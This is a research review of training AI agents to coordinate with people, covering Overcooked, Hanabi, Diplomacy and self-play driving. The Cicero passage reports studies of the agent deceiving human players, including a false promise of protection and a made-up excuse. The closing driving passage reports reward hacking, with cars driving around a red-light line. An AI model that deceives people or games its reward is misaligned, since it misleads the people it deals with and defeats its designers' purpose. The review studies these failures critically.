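Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, made a strong case for training with varied partners. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, first trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting weights and saves each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 of these partners, which are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. The partners have different conventions because they come from separate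 runs, and different levels of skill because they were saved at different stages of training.

In a trial with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than either a self-play agent or an agent trained with a cloned partner (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred it to both, although the preference over the agent trained with a cloned partner was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

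Tests with simulated partners show where much of the benefit came from. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 partners | Trained with the 32 fully trained partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 fully trained partners came from separate runs, so each could already settle on its own conventions, yet adding the less skilled versions more than doubled the score with the human clone. Strouse and colleagues observed that people spent much of each game standing still, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does. Some of the difficulty self-play agents have with people may therefore come from inexperience with slow or clumsy partners rather than from clashing conventions.

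The trial does not show that human data is useless, because it compared 96 varied partners with a single clone trained on roughly 50 minutes of play. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, found that agents trained with a clone built from too little data did worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated people. Starting the clone from the weights of a self-play agent, then fitting it to the recordings, produced much better partners. Strouse and colleagues also used a human clone to help choose which agents to pair with people, so their project did use some human data.

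Varied partners can also miss some human preferences, because all the partners in fictitious co-play learn from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every fully trained partner makes onion soup, so the agent never learns to help someone who prefers tomatoes, and it gets in that person's way and ruins the soup. The proposed remedy is to add partners with their own preferences. The project page, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, reports that, with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, this method scored ten times as high as earlier ones. But someone has to think of the preferences to include, which brings human knowledge back into the training.

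### Recent tests with people

Newer methods have improved on fictitious co-play and its relatives. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents trained on deliberately different conventions. In a trial with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen, the best of these agents scored higher than an expert human partner. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy outscored two earlier methods in a trial with 119 people. Practice with varied, suboptimal partners also helped in a trial with 40 people in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), but scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. The paper attributes this to differences in people's experience of the game.

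Jha and colleagues have now also run the experiment that Carroll and colleagues proposed. They found in 2025 that a single self-play agent trained across many kitchens could cooperate well with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). An agent that can't rely on memorizing one kitchen apparently has to learn more general ways of working together.

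Training in varied environments reduces the problem but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a simple game where two players must meet at the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play across many goal positions did well when the positions were new, but when its partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. Even among agents trained across many kitchens, some preferred to go clockwise around the ring and others anticlockwise.

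Their own method varies both the partners and the kitchens, and trains the agent to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a trial with 73 people in two kitchens, the agent scored higher than five others, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. However, none of the six agents had trained on human data, so the trial doesn't show whether such data would improve the best of them.

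### Hanabi

In Overcooked, each cook can see which way the other is walking and step aside. The card game Hanabi gives players less chance to recover from a misunderstanding. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints showing which of the partner's cards have a particular colour or number. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in ascending order, and loses all its points after three mistakes. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, so a misunderstanding can lead to one of these mistakes before anyone notices it.

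Carroll and colleagues cite a pair of Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable. The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, so agents from another training run might have settled on blue. A method called *other-play* discourages such choices by shuffling the colour names for one of the players during training, so that a code works only if it treats all colours alike.

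Other-play removes arbitrary choices between interchangeable options, but the conventions that remain are not necessarily ones people use. It also does not settle which side of the road to drive on. Left and right are mirror images, so a driver who must treat them alike and cannot see what the other car is doing has to choose at random.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, instead used about 240,000 games between people. Their clone predicted 63.6% of human moves in new games. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this clone as the partner has a weakness, because the agent can discover odd moves that happen to make the clone play well but would baffle a person. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues chose moves by adding a bonus for being human-like:

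score(move) = expected points + λ × ln(clone's probability of the move)

Suppose the clone gives one hint a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Their bonuses differ by λ × ln 9, or about 2.2λ. With λ = 0.1, the agent gives the rarer hint only if it expects that hint to earn at least 0.22 points more than the likelier one. With λ = 10, the difference would have to be 22 points, which is nearly all the points available in a game.

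Hu and colleagues used human data in three steps. They first ran searches with values of λ from about 1 to 10 to simulate human-like players of different strengths. They then trained an agent to cooperate with these players, using λ = 0.1 to keep it near human play. During real games, they used search to look ahead for serious blunders while keeping the agent close to its trained policy.

They tested this agent with 56 people of mixed ability. Each person also played with an agent trained on the plain clone without the bonus, and with a human expert they had never met. The table gives average scores, and the top row includes two newcomers.

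| People tested | With a human expert | With the agent trained on the clone | With the human-regularized agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The margins of error are wide, so the agents' lead in the top row could be luck. Still, the human experts did very well with each other and poorly with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, which they learn in online forums and other players may not know. People who play the same card game can therefore have different conventions, and an agent learns those of the people in its data. Here the data came from a website that many experts do not use.

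Agents trained without human data score about 16 points when paired with a human clone, compared with about 23 for the two agents above. This gap probably overstates the benefit of human data. The agent trained on the plain clone scored 23.2 with that same clone, but only 16.7 with people. Hu and colleagues did not test agents trained without human data with people, so the size of the gap with real partners is unknown.

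In a second trial, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The human-regularized agent averaged 22.2 points, compared with 21.2 for the other agent, and 32% of its games were perfect, compared with 23%. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The trial also could not separate the effects of the better human model, the bonus for human-like moves and the search during play.

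## Is it enough to start from human play, or must the pull towards it last?

Hu and colleagues kept a frozen clone as the anchor for their Hanabi agent throughout training, to stop it drifting away from human conventions. A warm start, which uses the clone only as a starting point, would be simpler. The board game Diplomacy offers the best comparison of the two approaches, because a research group at Meta built several agents for it that differ mainly in how they use human games.

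### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Every turn, all players order all their units at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Two units acting together can dislodge one, so players need allies to make progress, even though only one of them can win outright. But support counts only if it matches the move exactly. If France supports a German army into Holland and Germany sends that army to Belgium, France's order does nothing.

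In the *no-press* version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit where it stands. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If the others hold 10, 8 and 4 centres, a player with 12 scores 144/324, or 44%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

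### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. On each turn, one network proposes sets of orders for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. A search then looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and both networks train on the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the proposals can easily miss a good one. DORA therefore also tries small changes to the proposed orders and keeps those that do better.

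This worked very well in a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map, rules and victory condition. Five of its best players, including the one ranked first on a popular website, played 26 games against DORA. DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 4 points, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. It was superhuman but still exploitable, since an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained against the frozen agent won about 86% of games.

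In the seven-player game, DORA did much worse. A single DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. Yet a single SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. DORA played effectively with its own copies, but its way of playing was incompatible with that of other agents, including those from a second run of the same training. A single DORA among six from the other run averaged 7.5%, and 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

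The two-player result suggests that the size of the map and the number of possible orders did not cause DORA's failure. The comparison isn't perfect, because seven-player games are also four to five times as long, and Bakhtin and colleagues used smaller networks and rougher approximations for them. DORA may therefore have failed partly because it played weakly. But two runs of one method should be about equally weak, so weakness can't explain why they do so badly with each other. It is more likely that they learned conflicting conventions, as in the traffic and Overcooked results.

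### How a warm start wears off

DNVI (deep Nash value iteration) learns much as DORA does, but starts from clones of human players. In a variant called DNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), a frozen clone proposes the orders in every self-play game. The search therefore considers only orders that people might plausibly give, but it chooses freely among them.

An appendix to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* follows both agents through training. The table gives the average score of one agent in games with six copies of another. DipNet was trained to imitate human players and does not use search.

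| Agent | Training updates | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search with human-trained networks | none | 48.1% | 13.9% |
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

Both agents played worse with human-like players the longer they trained. In games with six DipNets, DNVI ended close to DORA, which was trained without human games, and well below a program that used human-trained networks with no reinforcement learning. Some of the individual changes are within the margin of error, about two percentage points for most entries, but all of them are drops.

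Freezing the proposals helped a great deal but did not stop the decline. Ending training early also helped, and the best agent in the paper used both. But to know when to stop, engineers need a good stand-in for human players to test the agent against. They can't detect the decline from the reward, because the agent may still be improving against copies of itself.

### A pull that lasts

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method called piKL, which builds the anchor into every decision. Each player maximizes

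expected reward − λ × D(policy ‖ anchor)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The policy comes first in this KL divergence, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues put the anchor first for their driving agents. Jacob and colleagues did not find the order critical for their purposes.

If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

anchor(action) × exp(expected reward of the action / λ)

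Suppose the clone chooses one set of orders 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second is worth 0.1 more on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. With λ = 0.1, the first has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1 × e¹, or about 0.27. The agent picks the second 0.27/1.17, or about 23%, of the time.

| λ | How often the agent picks the better but rarer orders |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
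| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

The penalty also limits how far the agent can drift from the clone. Copying the clone exactly incurs no penalty, so the agent departs from it only when the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1, the extra reward can't exceed 1, so the divergence at any decision can't exceed 1/λ. This limit is loose and doesn't control which human habits disappear, but it stays the same throughout training, whereas a warm start sets no limit at all.

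In the real game, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do. piKL therefore repeats the calculation for all players over many rounds, with each player responding to the others' earlier choices.

Jacob and colleagues found that whether an agent loses strength when pulled towards human play depends on how hard the pull is. With a stronger pull (λ = 0.1), search predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker pull (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human orders better. In chess and Go, search pulled towards a clone predicted human moves slightly better than the clone alone, since people think ahead and a network that chooses a move without search misses some of that. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%.

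By contrast, DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders and DNVI-NPU 37.8%, even though DNVI-NPU started from human play and considered only human-like orders during training.

### Diplodocus

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts piKL inside DORA's training loop and calls the result Diplodocus. Throughout training, the agent is penalized for differing from a fixed anchor, the original human clone. If it were penalized for differing from its own latest version instead, it could still drift far from human play in small steps.

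They also replaced the single λ with a set of values, and each player draws one at random in each round of the search. The agent therefore plans for a mix of players who stick to habit and players who pursue every gain. In games, the values were usually 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely.

The mixture matters most for predicting blunders. In the example above, the mixture and a single λ of about 0.0275 both predict that a player will choose the better orders 81% of the time. If the better orders were worth 0.5 more instead of 0.1, the single λ would predict that a player misses them about once in 9 million turns, while the mixture would predict about once in 70. The second figure seems more plausible for human players.

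Diplodocus draws from this mixture to predict what everyone will do, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, orders that people choose nine times as often as the alternative get a bonus worth only about 0.0002 of a win, so the anchor hardly restrains the agent's own choice in play. Human play influences the agent mainly through its predictions of the other players, and through networks trained on games in which every player stayed fairly close to the clone. The two versions differ in the λ values drawn during that training, which were 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High and 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low.

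BRBot uses human data differently. In its training games, clones play the other six powers and BRBot learns the best response to them, much as Carroll and colleagues trained a cook with a cloned partner. But the clones make blunders that people would avoid, and BRBot can learn to count on those blunders.

### Games against programs and people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games with a varied group of other programs. They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one.

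| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score with programs | Average score with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | none | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | warm start | 15% | not entered |
| DNVI-NPU | warm start, and a frozen clone proposes orders | 20% | not entered |
| BRBot | clones play the other powers | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | anchor | 29% | 26% |

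In the games with programs, a warm start alone gained little or nothing over no human data, given the standard error of 1 percentage point, while the anchored agents scored about twice as much as either. The test probably overstated the anchored agents' strength, because five of the eight programs in the group used the same kind of piKL search and so behaved much like Diplodocus's model of other players.

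The tournament did not have this problem, but each agent played only 50 games, so the standard errors are 3 to 4 points. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is too large to put down to luck, but its 4-point lead over BRBot and its lead over the best human players could easily be luck. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions, while BRBot ranked sixth and DORA 32nd.

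Since DNVI did not take part, nobody knows how a warm start would have done with these people. The evidence against a warm start comes from games between programs and from a comparison of how well the agents' networks predicted orders in about 630 human games. DORA and DNVI both moved away from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting human orders accurately and improved its score. This comparison is cleaner because Bakhtin and colleagues varied only how they trained the networks and gave every agent the same search settings in play.

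Three expert players also reviewed 28 games each without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They agreed on little else. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. The expert who called it exceptional also thought that its reasons for switching alliances were quite predictable and that an opponent might exploit this. One expert thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do, which fits a clash of conventions, but another saw it make easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone, which does not fit that explanation.

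### A lasting pull without partners

Two-player matches in the video game StarCraft II are purely competitive, so an agent has no partners whose conventions it must match. A lasting pull towards human play still helped. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its training combined a warm start with a KL penalty. In some games it was also rewarded for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings.

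The team added these uses of human data one at a time, in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of sides.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Warm start | 1,020 |
| Warm start and KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Warm start, KL penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning from a warm start raised the clone's rating by only 84 points. Keeping the penalty on added another 380, enough to win about 90% of games against the agent trained without it. The agent with no human data rated below the game's "very easy" computer opponent, at 418, although a longer run might have done better.

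Vinyals and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of exploration. Suppose an agent knows how to fight with ground units. If it uses aircraft clumsily and loses, training makes it less likely to use them again. It would need thousands of well-chosen actions in a row to discover that aircraft can win. The penalty keeps such strategies in use for long enough to improve them. A similar effect may account for part of Diplodocus's lead over DNVI, since we can't tell from a higher score whether an agent fits in better or has kept more good strategies. AlphaStar's ratings measure only strength, not how human its play remained.

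### Cicero and human guile

Full Diplomacy lets players send each other private messages. English is a convention, and nothing in self-play from scratch would lead agents to it. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, an agent for this version that combines piKL with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games. Cicero's anchor takes the conversation into account. In one example, when England agreed to end a fight, Cicero predicted that England would withdraw 85% of the time. When England instead sent a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an attack about 90% of the time.

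In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who had not been told they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

Cicero's designers wanted it to be largely honest, which took work because Diplomacy players often lie to each other. They used a lie detector to select human games in which players' messages seemed to match their later orders, then used those games to work out what plan each message expressed. The language model then learned to write messages that fit a given plan. During play, it receives the orders Cicero currently intends to give as its plan.

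This leaves several gaps. Cicero makes a new plan after every message it sends or receives, so a sincere promise can be out of date minutes later. Its plans for later turns come from a model that imitates people. A filter also blocks messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that reveals a planned attack.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game records and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England its protection if anyone moved there, and once England seemed convinced, it told Germany they could go ahead. Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of plan, because the deal with Germany came first. Their examples show that Cicero could deceive people this way, but not how often it did.

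In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside several copies of Cicero. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. To try to measure how often players broke their promises, the researchers used a program to compare the moves that players promised with the orders they gave.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to each other |
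| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. The players knew that programs were taking part and became good at spotting them, which may explain some of the suspicion. The count is rough, because only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the program that flagged them could not detect a false offer of alliance or a deception built up over a long conversation. The trick on England was of that kind, so both studies can be right.

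Cicero also seems to have won mostly through its choice of orders. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most helpful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres on average, which was indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

An agent held close to human play keeps human norms, and among Diplomacy players those norms allow betrayal. It is hard to tell how much of Cicero's deception came from copying people, because the game also rewards a well-timed betrayal. One lie is easier to trace. When a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's planner deals only with orders on the map, so the excuse almost certainly came from the language model's imitation of human players. Checking the recorded human games for honesty about orders would not have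 removed similar messages, which may well have been true when people wrote them.

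## How much human data does a driving agent need?

The clone that kept the Hanabi agent close to human play was trained on about 240,000 games. Driving agents may need much less human data. In the most careful experiment so far, a simulated car caused two thirds fewer collisions when its self-play was anchored to 30 minutes of human driving, and adding more hours helped little. But the anchored cars left the road more often, and nobody has yet tested them among live drivers.

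### Driving among recordings

Researchers use *human replay* to safely test whether a driving policy fits in with human drivers. They take a recorded traffic scene, let the policy control one car, and move everyone else along their recorded paths. The recorded drivers were reacting to a person in that car, so a policy that drives very differently is likely to get in someone's way.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used this test on HR-PPO, an early anchored agent. HR stands for "human-regularized", and PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They cloned 30 minutes of driving from 200 scenes and used the clone to anchor self-play in the same scenes. The table shows how each policy did in 10,000 new scenes.

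| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone alone | 43.95% | 14.40% | 19.05% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67.40% | 27.30% | 7.00% |
| Self-play with the anchor | 76.30% | 14.65% | 9.25% |

The unanchored agent collided only 8.9% of the time when copies of itself drove the other cars, so its difficulty was largely in handling human driving. The anchor nearly halved its collisions in replay, but the anchored agent still crashed about one time in seven and left the road more often than the unanchored one. Training was also short because the simulator was slow, taking five days to run 140 million steps.

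### From ten minutes to thirty hours

Cornelisse and colleagues used a much faster simulator to train for 20 billion steps in about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They made four anchors by cloning about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. The recordings came from Waymo vehicles driven by experts, so the anchors represent unusually careful driving. Every self-play car had the same sparse reward for arriving safely.

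The test cars drove in 10,000 new scenes where the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving. Since a replayed car can run into the test car from behind, *at-fault* collisions were counted separately. A collision is at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the test car and the test car was moving towards it. The table also includes SMART, the imitation model, which was trained on the full Waymo dataset.

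| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10-minute anchor | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30-minute anchor | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3-hour anchor | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30-hour anchor | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only (SMART) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

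The differences in at-fault collisions between the three larger anchors are within the margin of error. SMART needed far more data to do well. Trained on only 30 minutes of data, it caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Its low score in the last column comes mostly from scenes where it neither crashed nor arrived, which is unsurprising because it was trained with no reward for arriving.

The last column also shows that the 30-minute anchor hardly changed the overall success rate, but it replaced some collisions with departures from the road. That may be an improvement, because a car counts as leaving the road whenever any part of it crosses a road edge, even if it only clips a kerb. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives in the simulator, the cars crossed an edge in 0.8% of scenes, or 1.2% after the drives were rounded to the actions available to the policy. Some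 of the anchored cars' departures may therefore come from human habits or errors in the map.

The 10-minute anchor was not good enough to reduce collisions overall. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% of scenes because collisions that were not the car's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. With the 30-minute anchor, these rose only to 1.3%. The test may exaggerate this increase, because the anchored cars drive more slowly and the replayed cars coming up behind cannot brake for them.

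A car can drive well with a weak anchor because the reward corrects many of the clone's mistakes. The 30-minute clone completed 37% of replayed scenes on its own, while the car anchored to it completed 97%.

### The other human data

The thirty minutes includes only the data showing how people drove. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic, or 125 hours. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of scenes available for practice to see how much they mattered. The table gives at-fault collisions in the 200 test scenes where the car's path crossed other paths most often.

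| Scenes used for practice | No anchor | 30-minute anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Anchoring the agent to human demonstrations helped at every dataset size, but training it in varied places helped far more. Road layouts and starting positions are cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, though a project with only half an hour of recordings and no other data would not get these results.

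SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of data, caused collisions in 2.7% of the harder scenes, about the same as the car with the 30-minute anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their cars keep the same lead over imitation in these scenes, which is true of completed journeys but not of at-fault collisions.

The size of the anchor's benefit in ordinary scenes is also somewhat uncertain. An appendix puts the unanchored car's at-fault collision rate at 0.5–1% after practice in 50,000 scenes, but the main results put it at 2.1%. If the lower range were right, most of the benefit would disappear. There is some reason to trust the main result, because the anchor roughly halved at-fault collisions in harder scenes.

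### Slower cars and milder crashes

Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the severity of each at-fault collision from the change in the car's velocity, which predicts injury well. By their formula, a car that hits a stationary car of equal weight at 27 mph changes velocity by about 15 mph. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of collisions without an anchor, compared with 2.0% with one. The largest change was 33 mph without an anchor and 16 mph with one.

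The 2.0% figure is based on very little data. The anchored car had 62 at-fault collisions, of which one would be 1.6% and two would be 3.2%, so the figure must come from a smaller set. It probably represents one severe collision out of about 50. The drop is still large, but another test could easily give double the rate.

Speed probably explains much of the difference. The unanchored car finished its journeys in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while the anchored car took 64. The sparse reward doesn't include speed, but reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards so that earlier ones count for more. Here each step of delay reduces the value of arriving by 1%, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The simulator also removes a car when it arrives, so there is no penalty for arriving too fast to handle whatever comes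 next.

The anchor offsets this pressure to hurry. The unanchored car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver it replaced, compared with 5.6 metres for the anchored car. The sideways error also fell, from 2.4 metres to 1.3. A speed limit or a weaker discount might have brought some of these benefits without any demonstrations.

Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the anchored cars kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. They base this on videos and give no measurements of following distance, so the evidence is much weaker than the collision counts.

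The realism score compares the agent's speeds, accelerations and distances from other objects with those in the recordings. It rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving, but more data did not raise it further. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the clone's quality limits the score.

### Recorded drivers cannot react

A car can do well in human replay by learning that the other drivers won't respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars among replayed drivers instead of by self-play. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than any of the self-play cars in the earlier table. But when copies of the same policy drove all the vehicles, they caused collisions in 0.8–1.2% of scenes and did worse than cars trained by self-play.

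In another test, the other cars followed the *intelligent driver model*, a simple formula for keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. These cars can brake, but they don't behave much like people. In the 200 harder scenes, the unanchored car caused collisions 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the car with the 30-minute anchor, 3.6% for the 3-hour anchor, and 2.2% for the 30-hour anchor. The margins of error are about 0.4 points, so the benefit of a small anchor is much less certain when the other cars react.

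Live drivers would react in more varied ways. People playing Overcooked learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, and drivers would presumably do the same for a car that cuts in. Human replay may therefore overstate how often an agent that doesn't drive like a human would crash, and it doesn't measure how much that agent would make other drivers brake and swerve.

### A better anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues found no gain in realism from more data, but all their clones used the same type of small network. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much more capable anchor, a traffic model trained on the full Waymo dataset. This model observes the whole scene, while the car it guides receives information only about what is nearby. After training, the car runs on a network of about 65,000 parameters, without the traffic model.

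Chang and colleagues use the traffic model in two ways. A KL penalty, KL(policy ‖ traffic model), discourages the policy from diverging from the model. The car also receives a reward at every step, equal to a weight times the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the car's action. Before weighting, an action with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6. With this guidance, they could remove the reward for reaching the destination without losing performance.

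After a billion training steps, plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism. HR-PPO, with its small anchor, scored barely higher at 0.716, while the new method, with its large anchor, scored clearly higher at 0.741. The new method's cars also followed recorded paths more closely, with an average error of 4.1 metres, compared with about 12 for the other two.

As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths while Chang's cars were learning, so the training included some human behaviour that didn't come from the anchor. Every method in the comparison had this advantage, which makes it harder to tell how much an anchor contributes by itself. The two papers' realism scores aren't directly comparable, since plain self-play scores 0.680 in one and 0.710 in the other. Even so, together the results suggest that a rough clone is enough to prevent many collisions,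 but that lifelike movement depends more on the quality of the anchor.

### Norms written into the reward

A car can learn how to behave without human recordings. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained GIGAFLOW at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no demonstrations. The agent is rewarded for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in the centre of its lane and facing the right way. It loses reward for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration.

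This reward, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic, settles many of the conventions that a sparse reward leaves open, such as which side of the road to drive on. The map marks the direction of each lane, and the reward favours driving in that direction. The training maps include mirror images, so the agent has to learn to follow the lanes instead of always keeping to one side. It later did well on a benchmark that covers places with left-hand and right-hand traffic.

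The method also randomises the weights that each simulated driver places on the reward terms, and no driver can observe another's weights. Some drive cautiously, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The agent therefore has to cope with nearby drivers without assuming how they will behave, much as fictitious co-play exposes a cooking agent to varied partners.

GIGAFLOW's agent drove well in simulation. When all the cars had cautious settings, they averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Those cars were copies of one policy, however, so the result doesn't measure how well they would drive among people. In 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, the agent had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided five of them. The other cars in that test followed recorded paths but controlled their speed with a version of the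 intelligent driver model. GIGAFLOW's realism score was 0.62, better than some imitation models but well below the best ones.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach by training cars on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Their best car scored 30 out of 100 on a set of standard test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Much of the gap may come from scale, since their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on far less driving, but some failures came directly from the reward.

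The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the rest arose because the test used a different definition of a violation. GIGAFLOW had very few violations with what seems to be a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why.

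The cars received no penalty for crossing stop lines, partly because most stop lines in Tartu mark where to give way. They learned to stop when another vehicle was coming and otherwise drove through. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had learned much of the purpose of a stop sign through self-play, but not the legal duty to stop at an empty junction.

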